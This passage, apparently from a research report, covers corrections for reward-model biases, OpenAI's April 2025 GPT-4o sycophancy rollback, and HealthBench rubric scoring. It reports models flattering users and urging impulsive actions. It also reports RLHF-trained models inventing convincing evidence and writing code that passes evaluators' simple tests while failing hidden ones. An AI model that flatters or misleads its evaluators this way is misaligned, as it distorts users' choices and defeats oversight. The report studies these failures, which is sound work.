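$$\Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = -\frac{\rho}{\beta}$$

Rewarding length also increases accuracy somewhat when longer answers tend to be more accurate, so the correction removes that gain, but it helps when longer answers tend to be less accurate. The correction's effect on confidence likewise depends on how confidence correlates with length.

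This example uses $\beta = 1$ and two hypothetical reference policies. In policy A's answers, length has a correlation of −0.5 with accuracy and is unrelated to confidence. In policy B's answers, length has a correlation of +0.5 with accuracy and −0.5 with confidence, as it would if short answers left out both useful detail and hedges.

| Average after training | A, uncorrected | A, corrected | B, uncorrected | B, corrected |
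|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Confidence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The correction succeeds with policy A, but with policy B, answers become shorter, more confident and less accurate, as in the Llama experiment. Both cases use the same reward model, correction and test collection, so each test on that collection gives the same result for A as for B.

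The signs for policy B are chosen to match the experiment. In the proof's own example of substitution, length and confidence are positively correlated, so confidence falls along with length. Lamparth and colleagues count any rise or fall in an untargeted surface feature as redirection. That is a loose use of the word, since a fall in confidence doesn't suggest that the policy has found a new way to earn reward.

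A correction can also change the spread of the scores. For example, halving every score doesn't change the rankings, so a test of ranking accuracy shows no difference, but the model is then trained as if $\beta$ had doubled.

The theorem shows that such tests can mislead, but not how often they do. It also assumes that the test answers don't come from the reference policy. If they do, developers can reweight them with the formula for the ideal policy to estimate what training will do, although the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference policy rarely produces. Existing tests are still informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with varying amounts of label noise. Accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with the results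 of reinforcement learning. These correlations are high enough to weed out bad reward models but too low to choose between two good ones.

Huang and colleagues published a correction that fits a smooth curve of score against length across many prompts and subtracts it. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models and used each model to choose the best of 64 answers to a prompt. Across all prompts together, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For one reward model the correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, so a mild preference for long answers became a stronger preference for short ones. For another, the share of chosen answers that were correct on mathematics questions fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

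On general instructions, the effects were small and mixed. The corrected models' choices had win rates of 48.2% to 51.2% against the uncorrected models' choices. An alternative correction by Fein and colleagues did better, with win rates above 50% for four of the five reward models and 46.2% for the fifth. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, and they ran Huang's method at one fixed setting instead of tuning it for each reward model, so the comparison somewhat favours their own method.

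### What published corrections report

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five of them, quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of those five is the re-test just described. Twelve others found that quality improved on answers the corrected policy had written or selected, but did not report enough about other surface features to rule out that one bias had replaced another. The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in quality on such answers.

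None of the 30 therefore showed that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. That is a demanding standard, and many of the corrections may have worked. A developer who cares only about overall quality can reasonably adopt a method that improves it, even if answers also become a little more confident. The missing measurements matter more when quality is hard to measure, because a judge who likes confident answers would count the added confidence as an improvement.

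The researchers recommend several checks for anyone who proposes a correction:

- Use the corrected reward for best-of-N selection or a short training run, and report the change in quality together with changes in other features, at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
- Report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction.
- Repeat the test with at least two reference policies of different origins.
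- If quality doesn't improve, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them helps, the full correction overshot. If none does, it removed something that was part of quality.

The first check is the most useful, and for a small model it takes little compute because best-of-N needs no training. The Llama experiment fails the third check because it used a single reference policy. Passing all four checks would show only that the bias had not moved to a feature on the list, and few researchers would have thought to list triple spaces.

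### Separating length from quality

A flat penalty per token reduces the reward for a useful sentence as much as for a useless one of the same length. Other methods try to remove the reward for length while keeping the reward for content. ODIN (Lichang Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two outputs, one trained to follow length and the other trained to be independent of it. Developers then discard the length output and train the policy on the other. Chen and colleagues report that this removed nearly all of the reward's correlation with length and produced better policies.

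Fein and colleagues correct a reward model after training. The model converts each answer into an internal state, a long list of numbers from which it computes the score. The researchers average the states for padded answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and treat the difference as the direction that represents length. They then remove the part of every answer's state that lies along this direction. This narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers for both the old model that favoured padding and the newer ones that penalised it, without lowering accuracy on concise answers.

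The same method reduced the penalty on hedging. After the correction, reward models treated doubt roughly as a sensible reader would, preferring the direct version of an answer when they could tell the right answer from the wrong one and the hedged version when they got the ranking wrong. The method did not work well on sycophancy or on preferences for the writing style of particular language models, which no single direction seems to capture.

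Formatting may be easier to isolate than length. For *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one in Markdown and one in plain text. They used sparse autoencoders, as Movva and colleagues did with preference data, to break a reward model's internal states into features. They picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting and set them to zero during scoring. Across six reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose by an average of 7.3 points. Most of the formatting features were in the model's earliest layers, before later layers mix format with meaning, which probably explains why removing them did little damage elsewhere. RM-Bench uses fixed answers, so the gain doesn't show what a policy would write if it trained on the edited scores.

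Moya and colleagues change the training data instead. They add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in surface features, and label either answer as the winner with equal probability. If the model scores one answer $m$ points above the other, its average loss on the pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The loss is 0.69 when $m = 0$, 0.81 when $m = 1$ and 1.13 when $m = 2$, so training pushes the two scores together. A tie has no effect if the scores are already equal, so it makes sense to train on the ties with the largest gaps, which a developer can find by scoring them.

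The researchers tested this on a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO, a method that learns directly from preferences without a separate reward model. In one task, the model recommended hotels. Price, distance and star rating mattered, while other details, such as the age of the building, were only correlated with quality in the training data. In the other task, safe answers usually contained more emojis than unsafe ones. The researchers reversed both correlations at test time. With 500 ties chosen for their large gaps, the model picked the better option 92.1% of the time on hotels and 68.4% on emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for 500 ties chosen at random.

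Building a tie requires knowing which features are irrelevant and being able to change them without changing the quality of the answer. A program can easily delete emojis, but length is much harder to change this way because shortening a real answer usually removes some content, and somebody then has to judge whether the two versions are still equally good.

The theory of Ng and colleagues has a related problem. When the developer can name the suspect feature, their method recovers and scores only the part of an answer that is statistically independent of that feature. If the feature is length, the method discards anything that varies with length, which would include worked examples and explanations as well as padding.

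Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that existing corrections for length bias often went too far, and that removing length from the reward could hurt results on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Their method varies the weight on length with the context, so a request for a detailed explanation and a request for a date need not get the same correction.

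## Training ChatGPT on user approval in April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The update's training had included a new reward based on whether users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on ChatGPT's answers. This reward tracked users' satisfaction with what they had just read quite directly, whereas a reward model that favours length rewards something few people want for its own sake. The thumbs reward raises the question of whether a developer should maximise approval at the moment of reading.

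Researchers call the behaviour sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them excessively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to look better without improving. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

### The rewards behind the update

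OpenAI builds an update by training a base model on examples of ideal answers and then running reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including fresher data, new handling of users' saved memories and the thumbs reward. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

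A toy calculation shows how changes that look harmless separately could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal takes off 1 point for each unit of flattery, user feedback adds 1.5 points, and $w$ is the share of the total weight on user feedback. One more unit of flattery then changes the reward by

$$-(1-w) + 1.5w = 2.5w - 1$$

At $w = 0.30$, flattery lowers the reward by 0.25 points. Raising $w$ to 0.38 shrinks that penalty to 0.05, and a second increase of the same size, to 0.46, makes flattery raise the reward by 0.15. With $\beta = 0.1$, training at $w = 0.30$ makes a flattering answer about 12 times less likely relative to a plain one, while training at $w = 0.46$ makes it about 4.5 times more likely.

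These numbers are invented. In its posts about the incident, OpenAI doesn't give the real weights or compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs reward. The causal explanation is therefore OpenAI's own. It is plausible, and the company was admitting a mistake, but outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data.

### What the tests missed

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model because users had responded well, and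 later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were a poor check on the thumbs reward because they relied on much the same evidence: thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people used the model. The expert testers' unease was less precise, but it didn't depend on users' approval.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions in ChatGPT. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

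OpenAI's two posts suggest different remedies. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In it, OpenAI promises to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose among several default personalities. That keeps satisfaction as the target but measures it over a longer period. In the second post, OpenAI commits to testing for sycophancy before release, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. A judgement of quality can then overrule users' satisfaction.

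### The argument over approval

There is a good case for training on user approval. Users know things that outside graders don't, such as whether a recipe worked or whether they wanted comfort or a plan. OpenAI points out that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, and that no single default can suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. A company that overrules its users for their own good is being paternalistic, and may only be replacing their tastes with its staff's.

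But users can't report a consequence that hasn't happened yet, and they overlook errors, as the crowdworkers who rated assertive texts did. Their ratings also leave out other people's interests. For example, a man may approve of the advice he got about a quarrel with his sister, but his sister doesn't get to rate it. The charge of paternalism is also weaker when users want the truth and wrongly believe they have received it. Someone who asks whether a business plan will work and gives a thumbs up to false reassurance has not chosen comfort over accuracy.

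How much these objections matter depends on how often approval and quality come apart.

### Whether people reward agreement

In preference data available before the GPT-4o incident, raters already rewarded agreement somewhat. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of raters' choices in new pairs, about as many as a large reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

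Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The agreeing answers were unusually polished because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

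Human raters generally preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so their mistakes show that the false answers were persuasive, not that the raters enjoyed flattery. Optimising against the reward model did not always increase sycophancy. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but using the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model reduced other forms. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

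Rating an answer highly for agreeing with the user isn't a fault if the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI grader to judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena votes and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

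Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points on Arena, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena's voters, like ChatGPT's users, rate answers to their own questions, so Arena is probably the better guide to which answers ChatGPT's users give a thumbs-up. The comparisons don't control for other features, however, and some of the agreeable answers may have won because they were longer or clearer.

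### Errors that raters don't see

Training on approval can also make a model's errors harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paying evaluators more for correct judgements. In two experiments, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which choice was right. The reward model used in training was built from Chatbot Arena votes in one experiment and from people's judgements of similar arguments in the other.

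The third experiment used programming problems and gave evaluators ten minutes. Training rewarded programs that passed two very simple tests, because the researchers had noticed that people tend to check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
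| Judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Two simple program tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three, so most of the extra approval was unearned. After training on judgements of arguments, the model misled evaluators so often that their accuracy fell below chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, correctness rose and wrong answers misled people far less often.

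The models were small, and nobody can carefully read a passage of about 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so the error rates are weak evidence about careful expert review. They are more relevant to thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, since a user who rates an answer may not have checked it.

### Effects after the conversation

Even when an answer contains no factual error, its effects may only appear later. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines how flattering advice affects people in a dispute. The first version reports two experiments, and the 2026 version in *Science* adds a third, for a total of 2,405 participants.

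In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model either to approve or disapprove of the person's behaviour.

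After the live chat, people who received approval rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who received disapproval. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The differences were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.55 and 2.07 points for feeling in the right and 1.04 and 1.34 points for willingness to take these steps. Making the tone warmer or more neutral had no significant effect on either result.

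People nevertheless preferred the flattering replies. In the two experiments of the 2025 version, participants rated these replies about 9% higher in quality and rated themselves 13% more likely to use the model again. They also called the flattering model "objective" or "fair" about as often as other participants used those words for the disapproving one. This suggests that many wanted an outside opinion and thought they had received one, so their approval is harder to defend as an informed choice.

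The live experiment compared a flattering model with a disapproving one, not with one that gave balanced advice. The researchers instructed the disapproving model to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so part of the difference may be due to harsh criticism. Nobody established who was right in the real conflicts, and the researchers measured people's intentions, not whether they later apologised.

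The preference for flattery was also fairly mild. On a seven-point quality scale, people rated a chatbot that condemned their behaviour only about half a point lower than one that approved of it. But as with length, training can amplify even a small preference.

### Flattery in newer models

Sycophancy continued after the rollback. In tests between March and August 2025, Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

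In a more recent study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. The rate of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% depending on the model. The average rate was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Users who resist correction are presumably also the most likely to give it a thumbs down.

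Putting a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by an average of seven percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, so these figures don't show how often personalisation causes flattery in ordinary use. But they suggest that the personalisation OpenAI offered as part of its response could make the problem worse.

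Newer models aren't always less sycophantic than older ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0 models, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. Anthropic's own automated audit, as reported in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average of 1.60 and the earlier Opus 5 1.77, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The Gemini and Claude scores come from different tests, so they aren't comparable.

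Replacing users' approval with a written rubric doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric penalised answers that challenged the user's position, and the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong about the facts. The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, some on rubrics for 20 such values and others on rubrics for the opposite values.

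After 1,000 steps, the rate of unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% for the values and 36.9% for their opposites, and it was higher for the value than for its opposite in all 20 pairs. The effect was small even though the researchers had selected values likely to encourage flattery. With 20 values chosen at random, some rubrics increased sycophancy and others reduced it, so the result depended on what each rubric rewarded.

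## HealthBench, a rubric written by physicians

A developer can have experts decide in advance what a good answer to a particular question must contain, rather than rely on users' reactions. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, does this for health advice. It consists of 5,000 conversations that end with a user's message, each with a list of criteria for scoring the next answer. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes the company's aim as answers that are accurate, understandable and grounded in good judgement. HealthBench is therefore meant to measure the quality of an answer, not the user's satisfaction or the patient's recovery.

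### How physicians wrote the criteria

According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, OpenAI generated most of the conversations with a language model from material that physicians had listed, then filtered them for relevance, realism and consistency. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* adds that others came from people trying to provoke bad answers. Then 262 physicians, who had practised in 60 countries, wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

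Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points and concerns accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context or following instructions. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" cover recurring matters such as when to send someone to hospital. Several physicians validated each consensus criterion, and 3,671 conversations use at least one.

Advice to see a doctor is a surface feature, and cautionary phrases like it barely raised ratings in PRISM. HealthBench awards points for such advice only in conversations where a physician has decided it is needed. Because the physician has already judged that the advice would make the response better, the grader only has to check whether it is there.

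### Scoring one answer

A grader model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. If $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $z_i$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i p_i z_i}{\sum_{p_i > 0} p_i}$$

Meeting a negative criterion means committing the fault it describes, and avoiding the fault earns nothing.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, print some criteria with answers from DR. INFO, a medical assistant made by their company. In one conversation, a clinician describes a haemophilia patient with a joint bleed whose blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment with clotting factor. DR. INFO recommends fluids and more clotting factor but does not tell the clinician to call for help. The last column of the table shows what the same answer would score if it opened with "Call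 the rapid response team".

| Criterion | Points | DR. INFO's answer | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, out of 25 | | −3 | 17 |

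The extra sentence raises the score from −0.12 to 0.68 because the rubric counts the call for help twice. That may be the right emphasis for a patient going into shock, but an answer that said only "Call the rapid response team and give fluids" would also score 0.68. Any dose meets the last criterion as worded, so a literal grader would give eight points for a dangerous one.

The overall HealthBench score is the average across conversations. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official procedure averages the scores, then clips the mean to the range from 0 to 1. Ravichandran and colleagues' published code clips each answer's score before averaging. For two answers that score −0.12 and 0.68, the official procedure gives 0.28 and theirs gives 0.34, so results from different groups may not be comparable.

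### Choices in designing a rubric

A physician who gives an answer one overall grade can consider everything about it, including whether its parts fit together. But length and polish can also influence that grade, which is construct-irrelevant variance. Physicians also often disagree about overall quality. In *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians chose between answers to medical prompts, and pairs of them agreed moderately (kappa of 0.42 to 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Separate criteria limit what can influence each verdict, but they can miss qualities that no criterion covers, which is construct underrepresentation. For example, none of the four haemophilia criteria would penalise an answer that contradicted itself.

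General criteria, which apply across prompts, are quick to write and make answers to different questions comparable, but an answer can meet many of them with stock phrases. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, with 30 criteria for each case. On average the models met 60.2% of the generic criteria, which concern communication, disclaimers and compliance, but only 38.8% of those about the clinical content of the case. Prompt-specific criteria reduce the underrepresentation of clinical content, but they depend more on the habits and opinions of whoever wrote them. They also take longer to write, and physicians spent about 8 to 16 hours on each case.

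**Single or compound items.** In another of Ravichandran and colleagues' examples, a user demands a definitive cause for a headache and refuses to give any more information. One five-point criterion requires the answer to respond to the query and recommend professional advice. DR. INFO declined to make a diagnosis and recommended seeing a professional. It got all five points, but the explanation for the score mentions only the recommendation. Declining may well have been right, but the score doesn't show whether the answer met the first half of the criterion. Splitting the criterion would remove that source of error. However, splitting one topic into five items can give it five times the influence on the score. Some facts are also of little use apart, so an answer that gives the right drug at the wrong dose shouldn't earn half the points.

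If every criterion had equal weight, failing to mention a dangerous drug interaction would lower the score no more than leaving out a kind word. Unequal weights can reflect differences in importance, but they also add the author's opinions to the score. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians weighted their criteria without a transparent rationale or a formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. The formulas for grading essays suggest that moderate errors in the weights do little harm, so the objection matters most for the few criteria on which a patient's safety depends.

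Even a deliberate safety penalty can be small. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, gives 6 points for passing one safety criterion and deducts 5 for failing it. Raw totals run from −58 to +92 and are rescaled to percentages. An answer that failed only this criterion would therefore lose 11 of 150 points and still score 93%.

If a rubric has only positive items, the safest way to score well is to mention everything. Negative items penalize harmful content, but they often require the grader to notice a mistake, which is harder than finding a phrase. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that AI judges can overrate their own answers on HealthBench, and that negative items make this bias stronger. An item that begins "Fails to" may also just repeat a positive item in reverse, which adds weight without covering anything new.

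**Items that must come first.** HealthBench lets strengths make up for weaknesses, and it has no minimum. Zheng and colleagues give no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria. An answer that meets $s$ of them earns

$$\frac{\max(0,\, s - 9)}{21}$$

An answer that meets nine criteria therefore scores zero instead of 30%, and one that meets 20 scores 52%. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria but scored 32.9% under this rule. The threshold stops an answer from earning credit for a few facts, but any ten criteria satisfy it, so an answer can pass without meeting the most important one. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) uses a stricter rule, in which each score level requires everything in the levels below it. Good prose then can't make up for a missed emergency, but one grading mistake at a low level can give a good answer a low score.

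### How far physicians and the grader agreed

To check the grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that these verdicts cover 29,511 answer-criterion pairs, nearly all judged by exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians was 0.709 on macro F1, a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. Physicians' agreement with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. The equal weighting matters because 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. *Health-SCORE* (2026) notes that GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded the average physician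 in five of the seven themes and never fell into the bottom third.

This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 applies the consensus criteria about as physicians would. But the data include only those 34 criteria, not the tens of thousands that each apply to a single conversation. *ClinConsensus* offers some reassurance about criteria of that kind. Two groups of physicians applying its criteria agreed with each other at an average macro F1 of 0.77, and GPT-5.1 agreed with the physicians at 0.76.

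The physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion but didn't judge whether the criterion mattered, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a higher total score means better care.

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the causes of disagreement. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular answer and criterion, or on chance. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, 13.4% of cases in which the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Adding the missing details should therefore reduce disagreement, but this factor explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

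Clearer wording might also help a little. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that a criterion such as "does not overstate certainty" leaves the judge to decide what counts as overstating. Physicians disagreed more about criteria with evaluative wording, but wording and length together explained only about 1% of the variation.

### Whether higher totals mean better answers

Physicians' answers score badly on these rubrics. The Decoder reported in 2025 that GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3 outscored physicians on HealthBench, although OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies. In *ClinConsensus*, physicians' answers met a median of 9 of the 30 criteria, so at least half of the answers would have earned no credit under the threshold. Doctors may be leaving out things that matter, or the rubrics may require more than a patient needs. The experts who answered *WHBench*'s questions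 wrote 94 words on average, while models typically write 200 to 500. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion.

In April 2026, OpenAI released a successor to HealthBench called HealthBench Professional, which uses conversations with clinicians and penalises length. At least three physicians reviewed each example. An answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, according to a reviewer's summary, OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), so a 4,000-character answer loses about 6 points. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scores 59.0, while physicians with unlimited time and web access score 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

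OpenAI designed HealthBench, supplies its grader and makes the product that scores highest on it. Some physicians may have shaped both the product and the test. According to iXBT's *260 врачей из 60 стран проверили 600 тысяч ответов ChatGPT Health* (2026), a Russian technology news report, many of the physicians who rated answers from ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, had also worked on HealthBench. OpenAI's models may therefore do well partly because they have learned the conventions of the people who wrote the criteria.

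Some independent evidence suggests that HealthBench scores agree with clinicians' overall views. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which three general models scored 77 to 88 on 500 HealthBench items, while two specialised clinical tools scored 61 and 63. Twelve clinicians who reviewed answers to 100 real queries, without knowing which system had written them, also favoured the general models. But this is little more than a single comparison between two groups of systems, and it doesn't show that clinicians prefer the higher-scoring of two answers to the same question.

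There is even less evidence about patients. iXBT reported in October 2026 that nobody had published data on patient outcomes after using ChatGPT Health. Ravichandran and colleagues cite a trial deployment by OpenAI and Penda Health, a clinic operator, in which clinicians who used an AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That result concerns the benefit of having the tool, but to test whether HealthBench scores predict better care, researchers would have to compare outcomes across tools with different scores.

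HealthBench's average score is also a poor guide to how models respond to some kinds of patient. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an article in *BMJ Mental Health*, identified 332 HealthBench conversations about mental health. More than a quarter of these concerned postpartum depression, but only about 15 (4.5%) concerned a suicidal crisis and 3 (0.9%) concerned psychosis. Scores on the mental health conversations differed from overall scores by less than 0.05, so the average roughly reflected performance on mental health as a whole, but three conversations are too few to show how safely a model responds to psychosis.

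### Comparing totals with overall judgements

A developer can test a rubric's totals by having clinicians who haven't seen the rubric compare pairs of answers to the same question, then checking how often they prefer the answer with the higher total. If they often prefer the other one, the rubric may be missing something or have the wrong weights. The clinicians may also have been swayed by an answer's length or confidence, so someone has to read the cases where they disagree with the rubric. Physicians agree only moderately with each other about overall quality, so a panel's majority verdict is a better standard than one physician's opinion.

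*RubricsTree* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.876 between its automated scores for health answers and those of six experts, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.291 when a list of general principles was used instead. But the experts also judged individual criteria, so their overall scores were probably not independent of the rubric.

Agreement was much weaker on emotional support. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, took conversations in which one person supported another and compared an AI judge's rubric scores with the supporters' ratings of themselves. The rank correlation was about 0.40, close to the 0.45 they give as the limit of agreement between human raters. But many self-ratings were tied near the top of the scale, and Kendall's τ, which handles ties better, was only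 0.15. Kendall's τ is usually lower anyway, but the comparison provides little support for the rubric.

A total can also obscure a large change in one part of the rubric. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, while the average across all nine dimensions fell by only 0.32. An instruction to listen rather than solve the problem more than reversed the drop. Developers should therefore compare overall judgements with the scores on each criterion as well as with the total.

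### Separating difficult criteria from severe graders

An answer can get a low total because it is poor, because its criteria are hard to meet, or because its grader is severe. Rasch models, which educational testers use for exams with several examiners, estimate these effects separately. For yes-or-no criteria, the version with graders is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{met})}{1 - P(\text{met})} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j$$

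where $\theta_n$ is the quality of answer $n$, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of criterion $i$, and $\alpha_j$ is the severity of grader $j$. An answer of quality 1 has a 73% chance of meeting a criterion of difficulty 0 in the eyes of a grader of severity 0. With a grader of severity 1, the chance is 50%. With the original grader and a criterion of difficulty 2, it is 27%. If the graders overlap on enough answers, the model can compare two answers fairly even when different graders scored them.

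Differences in severity between AI graders are large enough to matter. On *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3% of the same criteria. Model rankings were more stable. GPT-5.1 and a model trained on physicians' verdicts agreed on four of the top five models. Rerunning a grader won't reveal its severity. In Huang and colleagues' study, scores varied about 15 times as much between different AI graders as between repeated runs of one grader.

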